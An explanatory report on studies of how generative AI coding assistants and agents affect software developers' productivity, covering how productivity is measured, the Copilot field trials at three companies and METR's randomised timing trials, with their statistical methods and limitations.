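# Generative AI in software engineering: what productivity studies show and what future developers need to learn

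## Coding assistants, developers' work and how productivity is measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code on request. The tools that write code run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text, including public source code, to continue a passage with plausible next words. A coding assistant is any tool that uses such a model to write, change or explain code. Examples include GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code, though developers work with each quite differently. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of professional developers had adopted a coding assistant or wanted to by 2025.

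Employers pay for coding assistants hoping to get more software from the same staff, and universities have to decide what to teach students who will use them from their first day at work. Both need to know how much the tools help. Dozens of studies published since 2022 have reported results ranging from large time savings to slower work. The results differ partly because the tools have changed so much that a study from 2022 and one from 2026 tested products with little in common. Much of the remaining variation arises because researchers measure productivity at different stages between an idea and a finished program.

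### How a change reaches users

Suppose an online shop rejects discount codes that customers type in lower case. Someone on the team describes the fault in an issue, an entry in the project's shared list of things to fix or build. Many teams keep this list on GitHub, a website that also holds the project's repository, which contains its files and their full change history.

Ana, a developer on the team, takes the issue and creates a branch, a parallel version of the code where she can work without disturbing her colleagues. She opens it in her IDE (integrated development environment, an editor for writing, running and debugging code) and finds the function that compares discount codes. She changes two lines and adds a test, a small program that checks that "SAVE10" and "save10" now give the same discount. Then she saves her work as a commit, a set of changes that has a description and can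 be undone. A larger job might take dozens of commits.

When Ana thinks the work is finished, she submits a pull request, which proposes the change to the rest of the team. Another developer reads the change in a code review and perhaps asks her to handle stray spaces as well. Once the reviewer is satisfied, someone merges the pull request, which adds the change to the main code. Customers may still get the old behaviour until the team publishes a release, a packaged version of the software with a version number and a list of changes. A team that runs a website might do that the same afternoon, while a team that makes a phone app might collect merged changes for a month.

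*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats these steps as layers of one production process, in which people or tools build each layer from the one below. Faster typing speeds up only the bottom layer, and typing two lines was not the slow part of fixing the discount codes.

### From autocomplete to agents

The first coding assistants were autocomplete tools. As a developer types, the tool sends the surrounding code to a model and suggests the next line or whole function, which the developer accepts, edits or ignores. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) traces such products back to Deep TabNine in July 2019, but GitHub Copilot was the first that developers adopted widely. GitHub released a preview in June 2021 and the general version a year later, which is why papers disagree about its launch date. In 2022 Copilot could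 have written Ana's two lines, but she would still have had to find the right function, run the test and do everything that comes after.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and developers quickly began asking it to explain errors and draft snippets, which they copied into their files. Copilot and Cursor built chat into the IDE in September 2023. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) counts conversational tools as a separate generation between autocomplete and agents. Demirer and colleagues leave chatbots out because people use them on many platforms and for many purposes besides coding. Their three generations are autocomplete, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents.

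An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching the repository or running the tests, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. This use of tools is the main break with what came before, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). With autocomplete, the IDE decides in advance which code the model receives, whereas an agent can search for code itself. Developers can set permissions for each tool, for example letting an agent read files freely but requiring it to ask before running a command. Programs with this loop, such as AutoGPT and Aider, existed in 2023, but the models weren't capable enough to use it well. The best model at the time resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real GitHub issues.

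Synchronous agents became usable in early 2025. Ana would now type "discount codes should ignore upper and lower case" into Cursor, or into Claude Code on her own machine, and watch the agent find the function, edit it, add a test and run it. She can interrupt the agent and decides which changes to keep.

Ana does not watch an asynchronous agent work, and first sees its changes when she reviews them. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue as she would a colleague, and the agent edits the code on a cloud machine, runs the tests and puts its commits in a draft pull request. The boundary between these agents and the ones she watches is blurry, since OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code both work in either mode. Demirer and colleagues distinguish the two by the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises. Product names are therefore a poor guide to which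 kind of tool a study examined. "Copilot" meant autocomplete in 2022, but by mid-2025 it could mean any of the three generations.

As of late 2026, agents finish many jobs that take a skilled person several hours, and some that take days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents do worse on work that needs judgement. In *How good are Fable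 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Four meanings of productivity

Those figures measure how often an agent succeeds alone, whereas an employer wants to know what a team produces with the agent's help. The "time horizon", a popular measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, doesn't measure productivity either. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, succeeded about half the time on software tasks worth around 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data at that level, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. This doesn't show that a developer who uses the model saves 12 hours, or even that the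 model can handle 12-hour jobs at a real company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work data.

Studies of people at work mostly use one of four measures. Researchers can time a task from start to a defined finish, or count outputs such as lines of code, commits or pull requests. They can also look at software delivered, meaning the releases or features that users receive, or ask developers how productive they feel. These measures can easily give conflicting results.

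Suppose a developer, Ana, works 40 hours a week. In a week without an assistant, she handles five similar issues at six hours each and spends the other ten hours on meetings, reviews and answering reviewers' comments. In a week with an agent, she needs only three hours per issue and handles nine. She spends the other thirteen hours on meetings, reviews and comments, of which there are now more. Her one reviewer can still handle only five pull requests a week.

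| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per task, from start to pull request | 6 | 3 | Time halves |
| Commits | 10 | 27 | 170% more |
| Pull requests opened | 5 | 9 | 80% more |
| Pull requests merged | 5 | 5 | None |
| Releases | 1 | 1 | None |
| Ana's own estimate of time saved | – | 2 hours a week | 5% of her week |

Every row correctly describes the same week. The time result depends heavily on where timing stops. If it ran until merge instead of stopping at the pull request, four of the nine tasks would not have a time yet. Commits rise faster than anything else partly because the agent commits after every step, which has little to do with value. The table also doesn't measure quality. If two of the merged changes break in the spring, whoever repairs them will lose hours that the first row has already counted as time Ana saved.

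Developers' own estimates of how much time AI tools save them are especially suspect. In one randomised trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had shortened the tasks by 20% (cited in Vella and Blincoe, 2026, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*).

### 187 markers, about five per study

Real studies differ far more than the rows of that table. Wittig and colleagues collected 45 papers, preprints and industry reports in which human developers worked with coding assistants. They listed every "marker", their term for anything a study used to indicate productivity or something close to it, and found 187 distinct ones. A typical study used about five.

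Time was the most common category of marker, with 84 uses, and about half of the time markers recorded participants' impressions instead of a measurement. Even task completion time was reported in many forms, including seconds, minutes, hours, percentage changes, ratings on an agreement scale, and the researchers' interpretation of what people had told them. Markers that look almost identical can also measure different things, such as the time until a colleague approves a pull request and the time until someone merges it, and one study in the collection reported both a longer time to merge and more timely merges.

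The obvious thing to do with 45 studies is to average them into one figure, and this fragmentation rules that out. Wittig and colleagues judged a statistical pooling infeasible and recorded only the direction of each result. In the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity they counted 167 results, of which 63% were positive, 23% neutral and 10% negative, with a few mixed. That looks encouraging until one splits the results by how the researchers got them:

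| Kind of result | Share positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived | 71% | 7% |
| Objective measurements | 55% | 14% |
| Tendencies that authors described without a test | 81% | 13% |
| Statistically tested effects | 54% | 13% |

Results are less positive where the evidence is stronger, though more than half of the objective results still favour the tools. Questionnaire wording probably explains part of the gap. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it slowed her down, and the researcher cannot tell which.

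There are reasons to treat these percentages with caution. Many papers contributed several results, which the pooled significance tests treat as independent, and only 10 of the 27 productivity papers were peer-reviewed. The direction count also gives small and large gains the same weight. The limitations are greater for questions about education, because Wittig and colleagues excluded studies that involved only students. Their 63% figure covers working developers, mostly professionals, and comes mostly from studies that observed them once.

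### What developers themselves count

A list of 187 markers doesn't show which ones matter to developers. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) put that question to developers at the bank BNY Mellon. They first used a company-wide survey, which around 8,000 engineers completed, to ask how satisfied engineers were with GitHub Copilot and how much time it saved them in a week. The 2,989 who answered about Copilot were a majority of those with access to it.

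While 86% of developers were satisfied or very satisfied with their coding assistant, around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Among the 2,754 who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and time saved was 0.34, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that differences in one answer account for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied with a tool that saved them half an hour a week at most, and more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or unhappy. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor measure of how much time a company's assistant saves.

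To find out what else developers had in mind, the researchers interviewed 11 people at the bank: three early in their careers, five in mid-career and three managers. They identified six factors. Two concern writing code, namely whether developers can solve problems without searching documentation or interrupting colleagues, and how frustrating and mentally demanding the work is. Two concern delivery, meaning how fast and how well tasks get finished, and how easily colleagues can review the result. The last two develop over years. Interviewees cared about whether they were still building technical expertise and whether they felt ownership of the code. Ownership also has practical value, because someone who wrote most of a program knows where to look when it fails in production.

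Software researchers often measure productivity with SPACE, which covers satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency, or the DORA metrics, which track things like how often a team deploys software and how often a deployment fails. Chen and colleagues found neither expertise nor ownership in either framework, or in the earlier studies of coding assistants that they compared. Several interviewees worried that juniors who accept working code without understanding it never learn to analyse a fault. One manager was less worried and compared some of the fading skills to handwriting.

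The interviews also show that the benefit depends heavily on the task. One developer said that writing tests, which might once have taken a day, now took an hour. Assistants helped less with improving old code, since one interviewee estimated that 70–80% of that work is reading and only 10–20% is writing.

These findings all come from one bank and, in effect, one product. The time savings are the developers' own estimates, and eleven interviews can reveal a concern but can't establish how common it is. Chen and colleagues also excluded agents from the study. If anything, ownership and expertise should matter more with agents, because developers write less of the code themselves.

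### How studies isolate the effect of the tool

Besides choosing a measure, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the assistant. Keen developers tend to adopt new tools early, and they might have been speeding up anyway. Researchers call such an outside influence a confounder. Common confounders include a developer's experience, practice with the tool and the difficulty of the task. Wittig and colleagues found 44 confounders across the 27 productivity papers, but 21 of them appeared in a single paper. The median paper discussed one, and 12 papers discussed none.

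Surveys are cheap, reach thousands of people and are about the only way to learn about frustration or ownership. Their main weakness is that they record beliefs. Repeating a survey with the same people helps a little, because it shows change within individuals. Vella and Blincoe questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, with 158 eligible respondents the first time, 101 the second and 95 who took part in both. They found that 82% reported spending less time writing code, and they describe a growing share of work that consists of directing, checking and correcting AI output. They deliberately left "productivity" undefined so that each engineer would apply her own understanding, which means that two people who gave the same answer may have meant different things. They also surveyed only current users of coding assistants, which excluded engineers who had tried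 the tools and given up.

Difference-in-differences uses records of what people did, such as their commits on GitHub. The researcher takes developers who adopted a tool and similar developers who did not, and compares how much each group changed over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

If adopters go from 20 commits a month to 32 while non-adopters go from 20 to 24, the tool's estimated effect is 12 − 4 = 8 extra commits a month. The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a holiday season. It works only if output would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the tool, which no one can observe directly. The main danger is that developers often adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, which would raise their output even without the tool.

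Demirer and colleagues use a similar design and take several precautions against this. They match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks and also active on the matched adoption date. They take the comparison developers from the same calendar week one year earlier because many apparent non-adopters now use AI privately. They also run the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI, to check whether the method finds effects where there should be few. These steps make a hidden cause less likely but can't rule one out.

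A randomised trial deals with confounders by assigning the assistant to developers or tasks by chance. With enough participants, keen and reluctant developers are spread about evenly between the groups. When developers rather than tasks are randomised, the main weakness is noise, because developers differ enormously in how fast they work. A trial with a few dozen of them may produce a confidence interval that runs from a slowdown to a large gain. Some developers may also ignore the assistant they are given, in which case the trial measures the effect of offering the tool, which is smaller than the effect of using it.

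Assigning tasks rather than people to be done with or without AI avoids much of the noise, because each developer's AI-assisted work is compared with her own unaided work. But the tasks in one person's week affect each other. A developer may learn something in an AI-assisted task that speeds up the next unaided one. She may also leave an agent running on one issue while she works on another, which makes it hard to say which hours belong to which task.

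Studies can also compare developers using different AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Using one fixed task removes differences in difficulty, but the result applies only to that task. The pilot also measured the newer model's gain over the older one, not how either compares with working without AI.

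## GitHub Copilot trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earliest randomised trials of a coding assistant, which also used a single fixed task. The researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release, and randomly chose which of them could use Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript, a program that reads a request for a file and returns the right reply. Timing ran from when a participant received the starter files until their code first passed all twelve supplied tests. In each group 35 people finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a 55.8% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

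That is a big effect, but the task suited Copilot unusually well. It came with a full written specification and ready-made tests, and it involved no existing code to understand and no code review. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had little reason to tidy their code, and the researchers didn't assess its quality. Writing a web server is also a common exercise, and Copilot's model was trained on public code that probably contained many examples. Ana's discount-code fix, by contrast, needed only two lines of code but a lot of work around them.

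*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It pooled 14 studies of productivity using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. Three company studies and four open-source ones are too few to show that assistants have no effect in those settings, but 55.8% is still a bad forecast of the gain an employer would get.

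### Three companies and their lotteries

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials in which developers did their normal jobs. Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, which was then only an autocomplete tool.

Microsoft's trial began in September 2022 with 1,746 staff, mostly in the United States, about half of whom got access. Microsoft randomly assigned access individually for 616 of them and by team for the other 1,130. Those selected got an email inviting them to sign up, with no other instructions. Accenture's trial started in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia, 61% of whom got access, along with a training session and encouragement from their managers. The third company, a manufacturer, gave all 3,054 of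 its developers access at randomly assigned times during September and October 2023, so it had no permanent control group. The registry entry *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024) lists 432 teams spread over six weekly waves. After removing people who weren't developers, had changed organisation or had started early, among others, the researchers had 4,867 developers across the three trials.

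The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. None of the companies registered its trial in advance, a step that would have publicly committed it to a definition of success before anyone saw the data. Microsoft owns Copilot and employed two of the paper's six authors.

### From an offer to an effect on users

Across the three companies, 30–40% of developers never tried Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those given access signed up in the first two weeks, perhaps because the others had overlooked the email about it. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. The control group then started asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, so use differed greatly between the groups for only a few weeks. Accenture's training got developers started faster, but take-up there levelled off at just over 60%.

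This makes a simple comparison of the groups misleading. Suppose a company offers an assistant to 100 developers chosen by chance, and another 100 go without. Each developer normally completes 10 pull requests a quarter. Forty of the first group take up the offer and complete 12.5 each, a gain of 25%, while the other sixty carry on as before. The first group completes 40 × 12.5 + 60 × 10 = 1,100 pull requests and the second 1,000. The offer raised output by 10%, which is much less than the tool did for the people who used it. Dividing by the difference in take-up recovers the larger figure:

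effect on users = difference in output ÷ difference in share of users = 10% ÷ 0.40 = 25%

The division uses only the part of the difference that the lottery created. Comparing the forty users directly with everyone else would bring back the problem of keen early adopters. Economists call the division method instrumental variables, and it assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. That is plausible when the offer is an email, but slightly less so when a manager is urging the team to use Copilot.

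Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than the rest. Cui and colleagues divide this difference by the gap in use between the two groups to estimate a 22.2% gain for users, which implies that the gap averaged only about 18 percentage points. The division also raises the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the estimate, from 3.8 to 22.0, so the result is as inconclusive as before. At Accenture, a 9.4% difference became 18.7%, also indistinguishable from zero.

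To get a more precise estimate, the researchers included later data and gave more weight to weeks when the groups differed most in Copilot use, such as March 2023 at Microsoft. Their main result was a 26.08% increase in completed pull requests among Copilot users.

### How solid is the 26%?

The published standard errors give these intervals and weights:

| Company | Developers analysed | Weekly pull requests before the trial (control group) | Effect on users | 95% confidence interval | Weight in pooled result |
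|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 0.86 | +27% | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 0.13 | +18% | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 0.73 | +54% | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | – | +26% | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The manufacturer supplied 62% of the 4,867 developers but has almost no influence on the pooled result, which comes mostly from Microsoft, because everyone at the manufacturer had access to Copilot within six weeks. The 27% increase at Microsoft amounts to about one extra pull request every four weeks. At Accenture, where each change to a client's live code goes through several reviews, the 18% increase amounts to one extra in about ten months. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, as published in *Management Science*, warns in its abstract that the results vary across experiments.

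The results also depend heavily on the weighting. Without it, the pooled estimate falls from 26% to 18.7%, with a standard error of 15.1, which is compatible with no effect, and Microsoft's estimate falls from 27% to 11%. The weighting is reasonable if Copilot helped equally in every week. If its effect changed over time, the 26% reflects some weeks more than others. A difference-in-differences estimate from the same data, which ignores the random assignment, is only 6.2%. It is far more precise but open to self-selection, so Cui and colleagues rightly prefer the experimental estimate. The two are barely compatible, since 6.2% is at the bottom of the experimental confidence interval.

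The main result leaves out a fourth trial, which Accenture began in April 2023 and abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect on pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37. Leaving the trial out is fair because the researchers had no record of whether the control group used Copilot before October. Including it lowers the pooled gain to 21%.

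Copilot probably raised users' output, but the evidence fits an increase of anywhere from a few per cent to nearly half. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete increased commits on public GitHub projects by 36%, which they call consistent with these trials. Their estimate for pull requests, the measure the trials relied on, is 11%.

### Why less experienced developers gained more

Only Microsoft supplied details of its developers' careers. Cui and colleagues split them at the median time with the company, which lay somewhere between two and four years, and separately by job level:

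| Group at Microsoft | Had tried Copilot by the end | Effect on users' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | 81.6% | +39% |
| Longer time at the company | 72.1% | +13% |
| Junior level | 79.2% | +40% |
| Senior level | 74.4% | +7% |

The differences in take-up are statistically significant, but the differences in effect are not. Chance alone would produce gaps in effect at least this large about one time in five for time at the company and one time in eight for level. However, the same pattern appears in commits and in builds, which turn code into a working program.

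Newer staff's higher take-up of Copilot can't explain their larger gains, because the per-user estimates already correct for it. Persistence may explain some of the gap. Newer staff were more likely to still be using Copilot after the first month, and because the analysis counts anyone who ever tried it as a user, those who gave up lower the estimated gain for longer-serving staff. But the gap between junior and senior developers is even wider, and those two groups were equally likely to keep using the tool. Newer staff also accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions, 25.4% against 24.3%, but that difference is far too small to triple their gain.

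The trials couldn't test why newer and more junior developers appeared to gain more. Senior developers often write less code, so a tool that speeds up coding affects less of their work. Newcomers probably have more to look up, and Copilot offers snippets they would otherwise search for online. Both explanations are plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance. When Cui and colleagues divided developers into quarters by their output before the trial, the gains from lowest to highest were 15%, 53%, 31% and 18%. The lowest quarter gained least, but it should have gained most if Copilot mainly helped the weakest developers.

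Other evidence is split on whether less experienced developers gain more. In the web-server trial, each additional year of experience was associated with saving about eight fewer minutes, a result just short of statistical significance. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by 85% among the least active quarter of adopters and 21% among the most active, although someone who rarely posts code on GitHub may still be an expert. By contrast, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that recognises AI-written Python to follow 160,097 developers on GitHub, and found that experienced developers gained while those early in their careers had no measurable gains. That study covers public code and infers AI use from the code itself. Short tenure at Microsoft is also a poor proxy for inexperience, since a recent hire may have twenty years of experience.

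### Quality, learning and agents

The researchers never saw the code, as Demirer told Walsh in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, so they had to rely on indirect signs of quality. At Microsoft, these were mildly encouraging. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, while comments, conflicts with colleagues' changes and time to merge showed no clear change. At Accenture, developers with Copilot ran 92% more builds, and the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Those developers may have been accepting suggestions and building the program to see whether they worked, which can be a sensible way to work or a sign that someone doesn't understand the code.

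No one tested what the developers knew before and after, and the control groups got Copilot within months, which prevented a clean long-term comparison. The trials also do not show whether people get better at using the tool. The difference-in-differences estimate for pull requests grows from 2% in the first three months to 11% later, but the experimental estimates stay at around 32% and are too noisy to rule out a change in either direction.

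All of this concerns the autocomplete Copilot of 2022 and 2023. Agents have since had larger effects on the amount of code written.

The junior developers' higher output shouldn't be taken as evidence of greater skill. They had already passed Microsoft's hiring process, and the trials measured what they produced while using the tool. A novice whose output rises by 40% may have learned faster, or may have handed over work that would have taught her something, and her pull requests would look the same either way. Maier and colleagues found no reliable gain in exam results across ten studies of programming students. The trials do support giving new developers access to an assistant and showing them how to use it, since they take it up readily and probably get more done. But finished work becomes a weaker guide to ability, because the tool seems to bring juniors' output closer to that of their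 seniors. Teachers and managers who want to know what a beginner understands will need to ask her to explain a change, or to find a fault without help.

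## METR's timed trials with experienced open-source developers

The Copilot trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the manufacturer counted pull requests, which can rise simply because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by fixing each task in advance and timing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports its first trial, which ran between February and June 2025 with experienced developers. As mentioned earlier, they took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had saved them time.

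### 246 tasks and a coin toss

The 16 developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old, had more than 1.1 million lines of code and had strict code review standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real issues in the project, splitting any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each issue, so they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. When AI wasn't allowed, they couldn't use any generative AI, including Copilot's autocomplete.

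Developers usually recorded their screens. They submitted each change as a pull request, dealt with the reviewer's comments and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. The reported time therefore includes corrections made after submitting the pull request.

They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A plain comparison of average times has the AI tasks taking 34% longer, but that overstates the effect, because by chance the coin had given AI slightly harder work. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes unaided, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

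log T = a + b × AI + d × log F + error

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the unaided time. Because the equation works in logarithms, the effect of AI as a percentage is e^b − 1. Here b comes to about 0.17, which makes tasks 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The lower end of that interval is close to no effect. The calculation also treats the 246 tasks as separate observations, although they came from only 16 developers, and another 16 might have had different results. The trial is decent evidence of a slowdown in this group, though its size remains weakly supported.

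### Felt speed and measured speed

The gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is much larger than that uncertainty. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, developers expected to need 76 minutes with AI, actually needed about 119, and afterwards believed they had needed 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

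The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI would change the time a task took.

This mistake is hard to correct partly because nobody does the same task twice. Domenic, a participant who works on Google's Chrome team, forecast 20 minutes for a bug fix that took 6 and 60 minutes for an infrastructure job that took 90, both without AI. With errors of that size, a developer who finishes an AI-assisted task early can't tell whether the assistant helped or the task was easier than it looked.

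The researchers also labelled 74 usable screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said the work took less effort, which may well have made the time seem shorter. Ruby, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes losing much of the gain from AI in ordinary work by opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, but says this happened much less during the trial.

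### Twenty possible causes

The slowdown is odd because developers were free to ignore the AI. Anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it, and the effect should then have been zero at worst. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The first is developers' misplaced confidence in the AI, which kept them using it despite the slowdown.

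Familiarity with the code is another factor in the slowdown. In the later part of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task before starting, and AI slowed them down more on tasks where they had a lot of experience. One developer who was new to a feature of the version-control program Git thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a specialised part of the code, thought an agent had no chance of doing better than they could.

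The size and age of the projects also seem to have mattered, since developers described assistants making odd changes in unrelated places that took time to find and remove. A fourth cause is that the AI's output was generally unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them reported needing to modify AI-written code. They spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

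The last of the five is knowledge that nobody had written down. A developer might know that a strange line of code has to stay because old data depends on it, but the model has only the code to go on. Maintainers' standards cause similar trouble. In preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of an issue right but left out documentation or tests. The problem persisted with newer agents. METR reported in its *Notes* for March 2026 that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the newer agents' changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench.

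For nine other explanations the evidence was mixed or missing:

| Possible cause | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Developers overused AI because they were in a trial | Some said so, but their results did not clearly differ from the rest |
| The tasks were unusual | They were real work, but shorter than average |
| Developers did more than the task required when they had AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, a difference that could be chance; those who reported doing extra slowed down less |
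| Developers did unaided tasks when they had more energy | They chose the order themselves, but none reported doing this |
| Developers traded speed for ease | 69% kept using Cursor after the trial; reports about effort were mixed |
| First versions were worse | Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be chance |
| Developers lacked practice | Slowdown was similar over the first 50 hours with Cursor; the one developer with more experience than that was faster |
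| Models responded slowly | Waiting took up about 4% of the time |
| Developers got too little out of the models | Running many attempts and picking the best might have helped, but nobody tried it |

The practice row matters to anyone who teaches these tools, but it contains little evidence. One developer who worked faster with Cursor may have been skilled with it, or may have become slower without it. Domenic had little experience with agents before the trial, partly because of company policy at Google.

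A later analysis by METR researcher Kwa (2026) strengthens the case that AI increased the amount of code. Kwa estimated that the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Line counts can't distinguish useful code, which would mean the 19% slowdown partly reflects additional work, from padding, which would have given developers more to read for no benefit.

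The researchers found evidence against the remaining six explanations. The slowdown was 24% among developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain it. Only 3 of 54 labelled recordings of unaided tasks showed forbidden use of AI. Developers who abandoned none of their assigned tasks still slowed down by 21%, and most developers were using up-to-date models. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own time reports. Other statistical formulas gave similar results.

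Becker and colleagues stress that these results are suggestive at best, because each subgroup had so few tasks. They are more confident that they tested early-2025 assistants where those were likely to help least, with experts working on old code they knew well. They thought AI might speed up work on small new projects and in unfamiliar code, and they did not claim that it slowed down most developers. The tools were also changing fast. Ruby began the trial in February 2025 and was struck soon afterwards by how much more the newer models could do with less guidance.

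### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with the same basic design. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, including smaller and newer projects. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results that February:

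| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 82 with it, which lets a developer finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither group shows a clear effect. In April, Bowley (2026) warned in *METR’s developer productivity research* about posts that presented the 18% as proof of a productivity boost.

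METR doesn't trust the figures either, mainly because developers kept themselves or some of their tasks out of the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

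METR made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers earned less for doing tedious tasks without AI. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Some developers worked on unrelated tasks while they waited for agents, which also caused the timing problem described earlier. METR (2026) considers the measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, but judges this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks.

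### What the missing tasks do to the average

Suppose Ana takes part in such a trial. She has ten tasks, each of which would take her the same time unaided. She submits seven, on which AI saves 4%, and withholds three that she can't face doing by hand, on which it would save 50%. The researchers see only the 4%. Her real average saving is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% = 2.8% + 15% = 17.8%

Nearly all of it comes from tasks the trial never recorded. If the withheld tasks were also longer than the others, they would count for more and raise the average further.

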